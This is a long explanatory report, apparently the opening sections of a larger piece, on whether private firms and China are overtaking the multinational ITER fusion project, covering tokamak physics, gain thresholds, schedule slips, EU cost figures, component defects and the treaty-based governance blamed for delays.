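# Are private fusion companies and China overtaking ITER, and would a multinational AI lab fall behind in the same way?

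## What ITER is for, and what would count as overtaking it

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States) are building it to test whether fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as an energy source on Earth. It will not produce electricity. ITER's *FAQs* describe it as a step between today's plasma physics machines and a later demonstration power plant. Two smaller machines may reach some of its goals sooner: SPARC, which the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building near Boston, and BEST, a project of China's national program in Hefei. Whether that would count as overtaking ITER depends on the goal.

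### How a tokamak makes fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest pair to fuse is deuterium and tritium (D-T), the two heavy forms of hydrogen. Each reaction yields a helium nucleus, also called an alpha particle, with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy, and a neutron with 14.1 million. Both fuel nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so only very fast ones come close enough to fuse, which in practice requires a temperature of around 150 million °C. At that temperature, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma.

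High temperature is not enough, because a hot plasma constantly loses energy by radiating and by conducting heat to its surroundings. In a steady plasma, heating from outside plus heating by the alpha particles must equal radiation plus conduction (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). Fusion power and radiation both grow with the square of the density, so packing the fuel more tightly cannot make up for a temperature that is too low. Below about 50 million °C, the plasma radiates more energy than its alpha particles give back, even with perfect insulation. Above that temperature, the balance depends on conduction, which physicists describe by the energy confinement time, the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which conduction removes it. Higher density helps because the plasma makes more fusion power for each unit of heat it stores, and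 better insulation reduces the power needed to keep it hot.

The usual yardstick multiplies the three quantities together:

triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

Wurzel and Hsu calculate that an idealized D-T plasma needs a triple product of at least 4.6 × 10²⁰ to release as much fusion power as the heating it absorbs, and at least 2.9 × 10²¹ to keep itself hot without outside heating (ignition). The units are particles per cubic metre times thousands of electronvolts (keV) times seconds. Both minimums occur at a temperature of 14 keV, or roughly 160 million °C.

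SPARC's design gives a worked value. *The SPARC Primary Reference Discharge defined by cfsPOPCON* (2023) lists an average of 2.7 × 10²⁰ ions per cubic metre, an average temperature of 7.3 keV and a confinement time of 0.77 seconds:

2.7 × 10²⁰ × 7.3 × 0.77 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹

That is about three times the lower threshold and half the upper one. The comparison is rough, because the thresholds assume a uniform plasma and SPARC's would be much hotter in the middle than at the edge. These are also design values, not measurements. ITER's design density is lower, about 10²⁰ per cubic metre according to ITER (2014), so at the same temperature its plasma would have to hold heat nearly three times as long to reach the same product.

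A high triple product does not guarantee a high energy gain. Higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, and vice versa, but temperature has to be in the right range. For example, the American tokamak TFTR holds the triple-product record for tokamaks because its ions were exceptionally hot, but the European tokamak JET achieved a higher gain (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*).

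ITER, SPARC and BEST are all tokamaks, machines that hold the plasma in a ring-shaped vacuum vessel. Operators let in a few grams of fuel gas. A large central magnet produces a voltage across the gas, which strips the electrons from the atoms and drives a current around the ring. Charged particles follow magnetic field lines, so the fields of the surrounding magnets and the current itself keep the plasma off the walls. The current warms the plasma, and radio waves and beams of fast particles supply the rest of the heat. Once fusion starts, the magnetic field also traps the alpha particles, which pass their fifth of the fusion energy to the plasma. The neutrons have no charge, so they fly out into the walls, where a power plant would collect their heat to raise steam.

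A tokamak performs better with a larger ring or a stronger magnetic field, and both cost money. ITER's designers chose a very large machine, while Commonwealth Fusion Systems is relying on stronger magnets in a smaller one.

### Why a Q of 10 is not net electricity

Fusion researchers measure energy gain by Q, the fusion power released divided by the heating power put into the plasma. ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts (MW) from 50 MW of heating, a Q of 10. No tokamak has reached a Q of 1, known as breakeven. JET came closest in 1997, when it produced 16 MW from 24 MW of heating by ITER's figures, a Q of 0.67. The National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel pellets with lasers, has passed breakeven and reached a Q of 4.13 in April 2025. But it is a poor guide to the tokamak race, because lasers turn so little of their electricity into light that Wurzel and Hsu put the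 Q needed for a laser power plant at about 100.

Q also determines how much a D-T plasma heats itself. Alpha particles carry one fifth of the fusion power, so they provide Q/5 times as much heating as outside sources do, or Q/(Q + 5) of the total. That share is one sixth at a Q of 1, half at a Q of 5 and two thirds at a Q of 10. A plasma that gets more than half its heat from its own reactions is called a burning plasma, and ITER's main scientific purpose is to study one.

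None of this includes the electricity that the rest of the plant uses. *ITER Power Values* (Krivit, 2018), a critique of how ITER presented itself to the public, reproduces a simple power budget from the website of the Japanese-European tokamak JT-60SA. ITER's heating systems are about 40% efficient, so they need about 125 MW of electricity to deliver 50 MW of heating. Cooling, pumps and other loads bring the total to about 200 MW. Nuclear reactions in the surrounding materials would raise the 500 MW of fusion power to about 600 MW of heat. If ITER had steam turbines, they would turn a third of that heat into about 200 MW of electricity, so the plant would roughly break even.

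Krivit's own estimate, in a letter to *Physics Today* titled *ITER's net loss* (Krivit, 2023), is less favorable. He assumed that the plant's other loads would use at least 150 MW and calculated a loss of at least 80 MW. The exact figure matters little, because ITER has no turbines. ITER explains that turbines would have added cost without helping the research, and that experimental operation would allow very limited generation anyway. It also cites cost as its reason for stopping at a Q of 10.

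A different plant could do better at the same Q. If heating were the only load, a plant would break even when

(efficiency of heating) × (efficiency of generating electricity) × (Q + 1) = 1

That happens at a Q of about 2.6 with the efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu consider typical for magnetic machines, 0.7 and 0.4. A commercial plant must also produce a large surplus and cool its magnets. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that this would require a Q of 20 or more, and EUROfusion's *How much more energy will it take a Tokamak* suggests about 30. A company that reached a Q of 10 would therefore still be some way from a commercial plant.

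### Seven finish lines

Discussions of "overtaking" ITER conflate at least seven achievements. The least demanding is first plasma, a brief equipment test that involves no significant fusion. It is also now a poor basis for comparison, because ITER's current plan drops the early low-power first plasma of the previous schedule and starts research later with a more complete machine. The next two achievements, a Q above 1 and a burning plasma, are physics results. ITER's full target is a Q of 10 at 500 MW for 400 to 600 seconds, which also requires scale and endurance.

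A machine could reach a Q of 10 without solving the separate problem of breeding tritium. Tritium barely exists in nature, and ITER estimates that the world's accumulated stock from heavy-water fission reactors is no more than 20 kilograms. It also estimates that a fusion plant would burn 70 kilograms a year for each gigawatt of heat, so at one gigawatt a plant would use up that stock in under four months. Power plants will therefore have to make their own tritium by letting the neutrons strike lithium in the reactor walls.

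The remaining two are producing net electricity, meaning that the plant sends out more power than the whole plant consumes, and selling power at a price customers will pay. Generating *some* electricity is much easier than either. A machine with a small turbine could do this while drawing far more power from the grid, so it has its own row in the table.

| Finish line | ITER | SPARC | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
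| First plasma | Yes, as part of starting research | Yes | Yes |
| Q above 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burning plasma (Q above 5) | Yes | Yes, by its design figures | Yes |
| Q of 10 at 500 MW for minutes | Yes | No: similar Q, about 140 MW | No: 20 to 200 MW |
| Breeding tritium | Tests only | No | Tests, with extraction and reuse |
| Some electricity | No | No | Yes |
| Net electricity | No | No: left to a later plant, ARC | Not stated |
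| A plant that sells power | No | No: left to ARC | No |

BEST's published targets are inconsistent. The project's conference abstract, *Overview and updates of the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak (BEST)* (2025), gives a Q of 1 to 5, which is at or below the threshold for a burning plasma. The research plan that EUROfusion (2025) released jointly with the Chinese institute sets a target above 5. Xinhua's *China accelerates nuclear fusion engineering, targeting power generation demonstration by 2030* (2026) reports the hope of lighting a first fusion-powered lamp. That would be a milestone, but it would not show that BEST could produce net electricity.

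Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to show a Q above 1 with SPARC and to sell electricity from a separate machine, ARC, a 400 MW plant planned for Virginia, according to Nuclear News' *From SPARC to ARC* (2026). ITER does not aim for any of the milestones in the last three rows of the table. *ITER and the Fusion Ecosystem*, from ITER's American partner organization, US ITER, states that ITER is not a model for a pilot power plant and that American fusion companies already draw on its know-how. If a company sells fusion power first, it will have done something ITER was never meant to do, perhaps with ITER's help.

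### The claim, and how to measure a delay

The claim that ITER is being overtaken has two parts. The first is that rivals will reach fusion milestones before ITER does. The rivals make this claim themselves. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* predicts that SPARC will be the next machine to pass a Q of 1, and Ye and Zhao (2025), in *Compact Fusion Device Reaches Milestone with Installation of Key Component*, write that BEST aims to produce the world's first electricity from fusion. The second part is that ITER is being overtaken because it is multinational. This is the part that would apply to a multinational AI lab, meaning a lab that several governments own or fund together to build advanced AI models.

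ITER could be overtaken for reasons other than its multinational structure. SPARC might win because it is smaller, started later and uses better magnets, in which case a single government building ITER's design might have lost to it too. The multinational structure might also have delayed ITER by many years without rivals overtaking it, if they turn out to be just as late for other reasons. The ITER Organization acknowledges that dividing the manufacturing among its members "considerably added to the complexity of the project", and that growing from four members to seven raised the cost. But it also blames the pandemic, defective components and the price of steel and concrete. Showing that the multinational structure was decisive would require separating its effect from all these other factors.

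That calls for a measure of lateness that works for projects of different lengths. The slip ratio is the time from launch to a milestone, as now expected or achieved, divided by the time first promised. A project that promised a result in ten years and delivered it in fifteen has a slip ratio of 1.5. The count has to begin at launch because a later starting point leaves out earlier delays. ITER's 2016 schedule put the start of D-T operation in 2035 and its present one puts it in 2039, so counting from 2016 gives 23 years over 19, or only 1.2, and omits every year lost before then. Even when counted from launch, the ratio can make a project look better than it should if it promised little at the start.

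A fair test of whether a project is overtaking ITER compares results with results, or forecasts made at the same stage of each project. The most common mistake in this debate is to compare ITER's actual delays with its rivals' forecasts. ITER's date of 2039 already accounts for factory closures, repairs to faulty parts and years of nuclear licensing, while a young project's date allows only for the problems its builders can foresee. ITER was once in that position too. Its 2015 review identified December 2025 as the best technically achievable date for first plasma. SPARC's dates have also begun to slip. *Core performance predictions in projected SPARC first-campaign plasmas with nonlinear CGYRO* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for first plasma, but by January 2026 Fortune (2026) was reporting 2027.

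Correcting the mistake does not by itself put ITER back in front. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was founded in 2018, so first plasma in 2027 would come nine years later. If SPARC took twice that long from the company's founding to pass a Q of 1, it would do so in 2036. That is still three years before ITER starts D-T operation, which it needs to pass the same mark. The same comparison can't be made for net electricity because ITER has set no date for producing it.

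## ITER's schedule, costs and present state

When the seven members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, they expected the machine to produce its first plasma in 2016. It has not yet done so. The current plan, Baseline 2024, has research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

### Four revisions of the schedule

The first delay came within two years of the signing. By 2008, after a design review, the target for first plasma had moved to 2018, which World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives as the original date. Construction began in 2010. That year the ITER Council, on which all the members sit, adopted its first full baseline, an official schedule and cost plan. The Council replaced it in 2016. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, proposed the current baseline in June 2024.

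| Plan | First plasma | Full magnetic energy | D-T operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – | – |
| 2008 | 2018 | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | – | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | None; research starts in 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

Full magnetic energy means running the magnets at their full design strength.

ITER's delay depends on which milestone is measured. The 2016 revision delayed first plasma by about six years, but Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (2018) reported a delay of 15 years. The larger figure matches the delay in completing construction, which moved from 2020 to 2035 according to Science Business' *Auditors say EU's nuclear fusion project still causing concern*.

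The slip ratio varies in the same way. In 2006 the members promised a plasma in 10 years, and research is now due to start 28 years after the signing, a ratio of 2.8. For D-T operation, the 2010 baseline allowed 21 years from the signing and the present plan allows 33, a ratio of about 1.6. A fair estimate lies between the two. The first is probably too high, because starting a research program requires more of the machine than one brief test plasma. The second is too low, because the project was already three years behind when it set the 2027 date for D-T operation.

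### Why 2034 is not the old first plasma

Under the 2016 plan, operators would have made the first plasma in an unfinished machine. Temporary plates would have protected the inside of the vessel in place of the permanent wall and the divertor, the exhaust system at the bottom. After a plasma lasting a fraction of a second, workers would have reopened the vessel, and assembly would have alternated with experiments for most of a decade.

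*ITER's proposed new timeline*, from World Nuclear News, reports that Baseline 2024 merges several of these assembly stages so that substantial research can start as early as possible. The plan also adds more testing of components before assembly. When the machine starts up in 2034, it should have a divertor, a wall and far more heating than the old first plasma required. Researchers plan to start using deuterium plasmas in 2035 and reach full magnetic energy in 2036. The milestones that appear in both plans have slipped by three years (full magnetic energy) and four years (D-T operation), less than the nine years between first plasma in the old plan (2025) and start-up in the new one (2034).

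Official sources differ on when research at ITER will start. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency for ITER, gives 2034. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, gave 2035 in its 2025 report on the agency.

According to the auditors, the new plan also switches the wall that faces the plasma from beryllium to tungsten, which should lower long-term costs and improve safety, because beryllium dust is toxic. But tungsten atoms that get into the plasma radiate away much more of its heat than beryllium would, so ITER will need 48 additional gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. The hot cell, where contaminated components are handled, will be smaller and simpler until 2050.

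ITER's members have not fully committed to the new baseline. In June 2024 the Council endorsed it as a working plan without agreeing to its overall cost. That November the Council endorsed the general approach but asked for further work on risks and costs, according to ITER (2024). The auditors noted that the Council had never formally approved the baseline.

They also pointed to two legal deadlines. The plan moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059, but the ITER Agreement expires in 2042 and the Council can extend it by only ten years, to 2052. A 2012 French decree requires ITER to be operating before April 2037 unless France allows more time. On the present schedule, research begins about three years before that deadline and D-T operation about two years after it.

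### Two defects and a regulator's hold

The vacuum vessel surrounds the plasma and is the first barrier against a release of radioactive material. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing 440 tonnes. Korean manufacturers made four and European manufacturers made five. Each sector consists of four segments joined by more than 1.6 kilometres of welds and must be accurate to within a few millimetres, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). At the ITER site, crews attach thermal panels and two large magnet coils to each sector. A crane then lowers this "sector module", which weighs about 1,100 tonnes, into the pit where the tokamak will stand.

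The first Korean sector arrived in 2020. Measurements of the early sectors showed that their adjoining edges did not match the design closely enough. ITER plans to weld the sectors together with automated tools that travel along a narrow joint and need a gap of predictable width. Uneven edges can block the tools or spoil the weld.

The second defect was in the thermal shields, thin metal panels that intercept heat between ITER's magnets, which work at about −269 °C, and the much warmer vessel nearby. Cold helium flows through pipes welded to the panels. In November 2021, a test revealed a helium leak in one of these pipes. Investigators traced it to stress corrosion, in which chemical attack cracks a metal that is under tension. Bending and welding had left the pipes under tension, and chlorine from a surface treatment had remained near some of the welds. The resulting cracks were up to 2.2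 millimetres deep.

The one leak would have been easy to repair. But other panels had gone through the same process, so any part of roughly 23 kilometres of piping might crack later, after the machine was finished and the pipes were almost impossible to reach.

ITER also needed consent from the French nuclear safety authority, then called ASN, before it could weld the first sectors together. ASN had made this a formal hold point because welding is very hard to undo. In January 2022 it declined to release the hold. It was concerned about whether ITER could weld the misshapen sectors soundly and whether the design gave workers enough protection from radiation. If the protection was inadequate, ITER might have to add heavy shielding, and ASN also wanted proof that the concrete slab beneath the tokamak could carry the load.

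The hold applied to welding, and ITER continued lifting components. In May 2022 it lowered its first module into the pit after 18 months of assembly. Crews lifted it out for repair fourteen months later, according to ITER's *Sector module insertion*. Contractors added weld metal where the edges of the faulty sectors fell short and machined them down where they stuck out. They also replaced the cooling pipes on the thermal shields. The repairs were still on the Council's agenda in June 2024, according to *ITER Council presents updated project baseline*, a notice from the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM. The next module entered the pit in April 2025, almost three years after the first.

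Relations with the regulator, which became part of a larger authority called ASNR in 2025, have since improved. ITER (2026) reported that ASNR had agreed to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules for pressure equipment, which should save time and money. The same statement, from the Council's June 2026 meeting, refers to a "proposed licensing approach", so ITER was still discussing with ASNR how to show that the complete machine is safe.

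### What ITER costs

ITER has no single agreed price. Members pay mostly in finished components, and the project credits each component at a value set in advance, regardless of what it cost to make. The EU's share is easier to track than the total because Fusion for Energy publishes audited accounts. The EU pays 45.46% of construction and 34% of operation and decommissioning, and France covers a fifth of the EU's construction share.

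| Estimate of the EU's share | Amount | Prices of | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | €6.6 billion | 2008 | Construction |
| After the 2016 revision | €12 billion | 2008 | Construction, without contingency |
| End of 2024 | €25.8 billion | 2024 | The agency's obligations, mostly up to 2042 |
| End of 2025 | €27.6 billion | 2025 | The same |

The European Court of Auditors highlighted the €25.8 billion estimate in 2025. A year earlier the estimate was €21.6 billion in the same prices, and the auditors attributed the increase mainly to Baseline 2024.

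Construction has become about 2.4 times as expensive as the 2010 estimate, excluding general inflation. The table's first and last rows show a fourfold increase partly because they use different prices and cover different scopes. In 2008 prices, the latest total is €19.0 billion, of which Fusion for Energy assigns €16.0 billion to building ITER. The rest pays for operation, later obligations such as decommissioning, and other work, including fusion projects with Japan and a materials-testing facility in Spain. Comparing construction costs in 2008 prices removes most of the difference in prices and scope, but the comparison is still imperfect because the new figure includes an allowance for risks.

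About €1.3 billion of the increase during 2025, in 2025 prices, was a real rise, and the remaining half a billion or so came from restating older sums in 2025 prices. Fusion for Energy attributed somewhat less than half of the real rise to the new baseline, and most of the rest to a costlier facility for maintenance and radioactive waste and to risks in the Spanish project.

The EU total leaves out some large future costs. It includes almost no spending after 2042, although the project is now due to run until 2059. The sums the agency sets aside for decommissioning still follow the 2016 plan.

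Figures for the whole project are much less reliable. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) repeats a €22 billion estimate from the nuclear news agency NucNet. That is less than the EU now expects to spend on its own share, so it must have an older or narrower basis. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the cost at $65 billion, while ITER's own figure was $22 billion. Dividing the EU's current construction cost of €23.3 billion by its 45.46% share gives about €51 billion, but this estimate holds only if every member's components cost as much as Europe's for the same credit. Most members do not publish the figures needed to check this.

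By the end of 2025 the EU had paid about half of what it expects to spend on ITER's construction. It also cut the agency's budget for 2021–2027 by €1.05 billion, or 19%, and the auditors warned that the EU and France might not be able to sustain the higher contributions.

### Progress by late 2026

Assembly has gone well since the repairs. ITER installed three modules in 2025 and planned four for 2026, according to ITER's *Vacuum vessel assembly*. It completed the last of those four on 26 November, so seven of the nine are now in the pit. The lifts have become quicker. Lifting the fifth module took 36 hours in June, according to a post reproduced in the British Cryogenics Council's *The lift of sector module #4 is underway* (2026). The sixth took about 30 hours in July and the seventh about 24.

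The seventh module was also the first that had to fit between two already in place. The crew lowered it 140 millimetres outside its final position, according to Voltgrid News, which drew on ITER's report *A tight squeeze*. Because the modules are wedge-shaped, this opened a gap on both sides, but the clearance still fell to 48 millimetres. The crew paused repeatedly during the four-hour descent to let the load stop swinging. Special tables will now move the module to within half a millimetre of its final position.

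The last vacuum vessel sector reached the site in early October 2026, 16 years after Europe began making its five sectors. World Nuclear News described it as the last large component ITER was waiting for. Jens Reich, ITER's assembly program manager, expects all nine modules to be in the pit by early spring 2027, while NucNet gives the second quarter. Either date leaves less than nine months to turn the last sector into a module and install it. The first module took 18 months to assemble, so the schedule depends on the crews continuing to work much faster than they did in 2021.

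NucNet puts the project about six months ahead of Baseline 2024. In November 2025, the Council reported that ITER's schedule and cost indexes had both been above 1.0 in 2024 and 2025, which means that the project completed more work than planned and did so for less money than budgeted (ITER, 2025). Fusion for Energy measures the share of milestones due by a given date that it has completed. Its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) gives a score of 91%, above the agency's target and its highest so far.

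These results show that the present management can keep to a plan, which ITER often failed to do before, but they do not recover the lost years. ITER made the plan in 2024, when it already knew about the defects, and allowed time to repair them. The six-month lead was about the same in November as in July, even though the lifts had become faster.

Harder work begins once all nine modules are in place, when crews must align the sectors and weld them into a single ring 19.4 metres across. Twelve robots will do the welding and must avoid distorting the ring (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). Weld metal shrinks as it cools and pulls on the steel around it, so an error at one joint can shift the others. The empty vessel will weigh about 5,200 tonnes, and crews will then install another 3,300 tonnes of equipment inside it. After that, operators have to cool the magnets and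 commission systems that have never worked together. Fusion for Energy's governing board described this as an "increasingly demanding implementation phase". Crews could get better at lifting modules through repetition, but much of the remaining work offers fewer chances to practise.

### What ITER would add if others finish first

The European Court of Auditors listed loss of relevance as a risk of the new schedule, because important milestones now come later in the project while competitors outside the EU are advancing. If SPARC reaches its design gain, ITER will not be the first tokamak to pass a Q of 1 or to study a burning plasma. It would still test whether the same physics holds in a much larger plasma with a weaker magnetic field, which matters to anyone designing a plant of a different size.

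ITER's clearest remaining advantage is that its full-power pulses should last at least 400 seconds, compared with about ten for SPARC. Longer pulses matter because some processes take minutes to develop. The electric current slowly redistributes itself inside the plasma, which can make a stable plasma unstable, and the wall heats up, erodes and absorbs tritium. Other tokamaks have held plasmas for more than 1,000 seconds, but without significant fusion power. ITER would combine long pulses with the heat and neutrons of a burning plasma. It will also have around 50 measuring systems, many more than a commercial plant could justify, so researchers should be able to find out why a plasma behaves as it does.

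ITER's tests of tritium breeding are valuable too, but they may come late. Members will place test modules containing lithium in openings in the vessel wall, and researchers will measure how much tritium they can extract. The full test needs the neutrons of D-T operation, so its main results cannot arrive before 2039. A company that wants to open a power plant in the 2030s will have to solve the breeding problem without them. Preparations in Europe are also behind, because difficult negotiations delayed an order for the special steel needed to qualify the test modules, according to Fusion for Energy's accounts for 2025. BEST also plans breeding tests and may have results sooner.

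Such a company can already use ITER's experience of designing and building a tokamak. In November 2023 the Council asked the ITER Organization to work with private fusion firms, and about 350 people attended a first workshop in May 2024, according to a presentation by ITER's Alain Becoulet. The resulting Private Sector Fusion Engagement project offers companies a design handbook, a systematic way to request ITER documents and discussions with its experts. ITER is also releasing some of its scientific software as open source. Legal restrictions and the time ITER's staff can spare limit access. In June 2026 the Council praised the project for passing on technical knowledge, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

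Private fusion companies also benefit, less directly, from ITER's suppliers and its dealings with regulators. Fusion for Energy has awarded about €7.2 billion in some 1,430 contracts to more than 2,300 European companies, many of which had to learn to make parts that nobody had made before. Private developers can hire the same suppliers. The Council also expects the French decision on pressure equipment to help establish suitable rules for later tokamaks, which could spare their builders some of the licensing work that ITER had to do first.

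## How ITER is governed, and whether that caused the delays

ITER's seven members own the project jointly under a treaty, and each builds part of the machine at home. The treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), makes the ITER Organization responsible for designing the machine and assembling it in France. A Council with up to four representatives from each member supervises the organization and normally meets twice a year. A director-general runs the organization for a five-year term, which the Council can extend once.

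### Who decides, who pays and who builds

The Council needs unanimity for the most important decisions, including the choice of director-general, the management structure, the total budget and the members' shares of the cost, so any member can block them. On most other matters, including annual updates to the schedule, the members must try to reach consensus, but if they fail they can vote, with each vote weighted by the member's contribution. However, a new schedule that exceeds the agreed budget needs unanimity. The Council also cannot change who makes which part without the consent of the members concerned, and decisions on safety and licensing need the agreement of the EU as host.

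The EU pays just under half of construction costs and the other six members pay 9.09% each. Members contribute mostly in kind, by supplying finished components that their domestic agencies order from manufacturers. The ITER Organization writes the specifications, sets the delivery dates and is responsible for the quality of the whole machine, but the agencies hold most of the contracts. Members also contribute cash, which pays for the ITER Organization's staff, inspections and assembly work.

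This arrangement exists partly because governments wanted industrial experience from ITER as well as scientific results. The 2005 law that authorized American participation, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes in *ITER* (2025), requires that American manufacturers make at least a proportionate share of ITER's high-technology parts. It also forbids the United States to pay for cost overruns on parts made elsewhere. With several governments wanting advanced work, the members split many of the systems. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, gives the current division:

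| System | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Vertical ring of magnet coils (toroidal field coils) | Europe 10, Japan 9, including a spare |
| Horizontal magnet coils (poloidal field coils) | Europe 4, China 1, Russia 1 |
| Central magnet | United States |
| Vacuum vessel | Europe 5 sectors, Korea 4 |
| Divertor | Parts from Europe, Japan and Russia, put together in China |

When members split a system between them, they duplicate some tooling and learning. Europe and Japan each had to set up production of the same 300-tonne coils. Europe divided the stages of production among three groups of companies, while Japan had two suppliers that each managed the whole process. But splitting can also add capacity. Before ITER, the world made about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium-tin superconductor used in ITER's strongest magnets. Nine suppliers in six members raised this to a peak of 100 tonnes a year and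 delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years.

Members later agreed to buy some simple parts together, and the savings give a rough idea of how much splitting purchases costs. The EU, for example, buys all the cable trays for American components. By February 2014, joint and centralized purchases had saved the United States about $120 million, or about 3% of its expected cost, according to *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Splitting purchases of complex parts such as magnets could add much more to the cost, but GAO did not estimate how much.

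### How a change reaches the vacuum vessel

ITER's design was still changing when the members signed the agreement. In 2007 a design review called for extensive changes, and the ITER Organization took much longer than planned to define what the members should build. This delayed American orders for components, according to GAO.

A change is harder to make once an agency has signed a manufacturing contract. The manufacturer asks for more money and time, and the agency has to pay. But the member's credit stays fixed, so the agency has good reason to dispute the change or ask the ITER Organization, which all seven members fund, to pay for it. If the change also affects the magnet coils that fit around the vessel, European or Japanese officials may have to reopen their contracts too. The commentary *Pull together for fusion* describes an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the ITER Organization,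 the members and their suppliers, which had already cost tens of millions of euros. That is little for a project of ITER's size, so the lost time probably mattered more.

The members originally assigned seven of the vessel's nine sectors to Europe and two to Korea. In 2016 they moved two of Europe's sectors to Korea, as World Nuclear News reports. A single owner could have placed a new order, whereas ITER needed the Council's approval and the consent of both members. But the project had a second producer because it had split the work. Korea delivered its last sector in November 2024, almost two years before Europe did. The head of the EU's agency credited Korea's experience with helping Europe to finish.

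Having two producers did not prevent faults. Barabaschi lists six sectors whose misshapen edges needed repair. Korea made only four sectors, so at least two of the six must have been European. This suggests the part was very hard to make, although better quality control might have caught the problem before it spread to a second supply chain. Extra work at the site raises assembly costs, which the members share through their cash contributions unless the project can recover the money from a supplier.

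The French regulator still has to authorize the welding, and ITER planned to submit the necessary file on the vessel in 2026.

ITER is still making late design changes. When it switched to a tungsten wall, manufacturers had already finished more than half of the steel blocks that carry the wall panels. Designers are now making some panels thicker and others thinner to fit the existing blocks. The US Department of Energy told the Congressional Research Service that the change of material would cost about $1 billion.

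### What the reviews found

The agreement requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. A team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, produced the best-known one in 2013. The Council received the results that October, and the executive summary later leaked to the *New Yorker*. The team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). It called ITER's leadership weak and criticized its poor relations with the domestic agencies. The team's 11 recommendations included replacing the director-general, Osamu Motojima, and removing at least half of the senior managers.

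The team also found that senior managers had refused to change the official 2010 schedule even after staff had drawn up more realistic ones. Staff could not openly challenge the official schedule. This failure of management could also have happened in a national project.

The Council's response to earlier criticism is stronger evidence against the consortium. The Council had not acted on many recommendations from a 2009 assessment, and an Indian team raised many of the same problems in 2011. The Madia team blamed the Council's reliance on consensus for leading it to avoid or delay difficult decisions.

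The treaty was only partly responsible for this. The Council could have used weighted voting on some of the disputed issues, including annual schedule updates, but it rarely forced a decision. The US Department of Energy circulated papers on ITER's scheduling problems but made no formal proposal for the Council to vote on. Department officials told GAO that earlier chairs had put off substantive discussion and run meetings mainly to achieve consensus.

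Replacing the director-general, by contrast, did require unanimity, and politics had shaped the appointment from the start. When Japan lost the competition to host ITER, the EU promised to support a Japanese candidate for the post. It also gave up manufacturing work worth about 10% of construction costs and accepted a larger share of Japanese staff, according to the European Commission in 2006. The first two directors-general were both Japanese. In February 2014, the Council agreed to carry out reforms in response to all of Madia's recommendations, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). But the next director-general was not appointed until March 2015, 17 months after the assessment.

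The Madia team was looking for management problems. It could show that ITER was badly run, but not how many years of delay this had caused or how a single owner would have performed.

GAO provides more help with the causes because it broke down the growth in American costs. Over a year, its auditors examined project documents, compared the estimates with their own best-practice guides and interviewed ten experts in fusion and project management. The expected cost of the American contribution had risen from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2013, and its completion date had slipped from 2013 to 2033. The main reasons for growth after 2008 were:

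- about $770 million for a better understanding of what the hardware would cost as designs matured
- about $681 million for larger allowances for risk
- about $544 million for delays, both in ITER's schedule and because of limits on American funding
- about $348 million for larger cash payments to the ITER Organization

The largest item arose mainly because so little was known about the hardware when the United States made its commitment. The delays had both domestic and international causes. The US government had planned to spend a flat $225 million a year on ITER, partly to protect the rest of its fusion program, and officials admitted that this made the work slower and less efficient. A purely national project could face a similar budget limit. Still, eight of GAO's ten experts said the Department of Energy lacked enough information from the ITER Organization and other members to plan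 properly, and seven said ITER's international structure and management contributed to its difficulties.

Reviews found management problems within the EU's own agency, Fusion for Energy. An Ernst & Young report for the European Parliament called its decision-making "cumbersome" and judged that the agency had not been fit to operate independently when it began doing so in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). More recently, the European Court of Auditors found weaknesses in how the agency handles risk. The agency concentrated on the risks of building its components and paid less attention to staffing, its heavy use of outside contractors and compliance with staff rules, according to Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

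The European Commission also completed an interim evaluation of Fusion for Energy on 1 October 2026, listed in InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación intermedia Empresa Común Europea para el ITER* (2026) as COM(2026) 528. It covers how the agency has applied the EU's 2021 decision on its work. Like the other European reviews, it concerns one of ITER's seven agencies, not the Council. A weak agency is not in itself an argument against consortiums, since national governments have weak agencies too. But ITER depends on all seven, so a serious delay at one can hold up the rest.

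### Reforms under the same treaty

Before 2015, each member supplied one of the deputy directors-general. These deputies ran large departments of the ITER Organization while also representing their governments, according to *Pull together for fusion*. Motojima considered them an essential link to the domestic agencies, but their loyalties were split between ITER and their governments. In December 2013 he asked the Council for more authority (Motojima, 2013).

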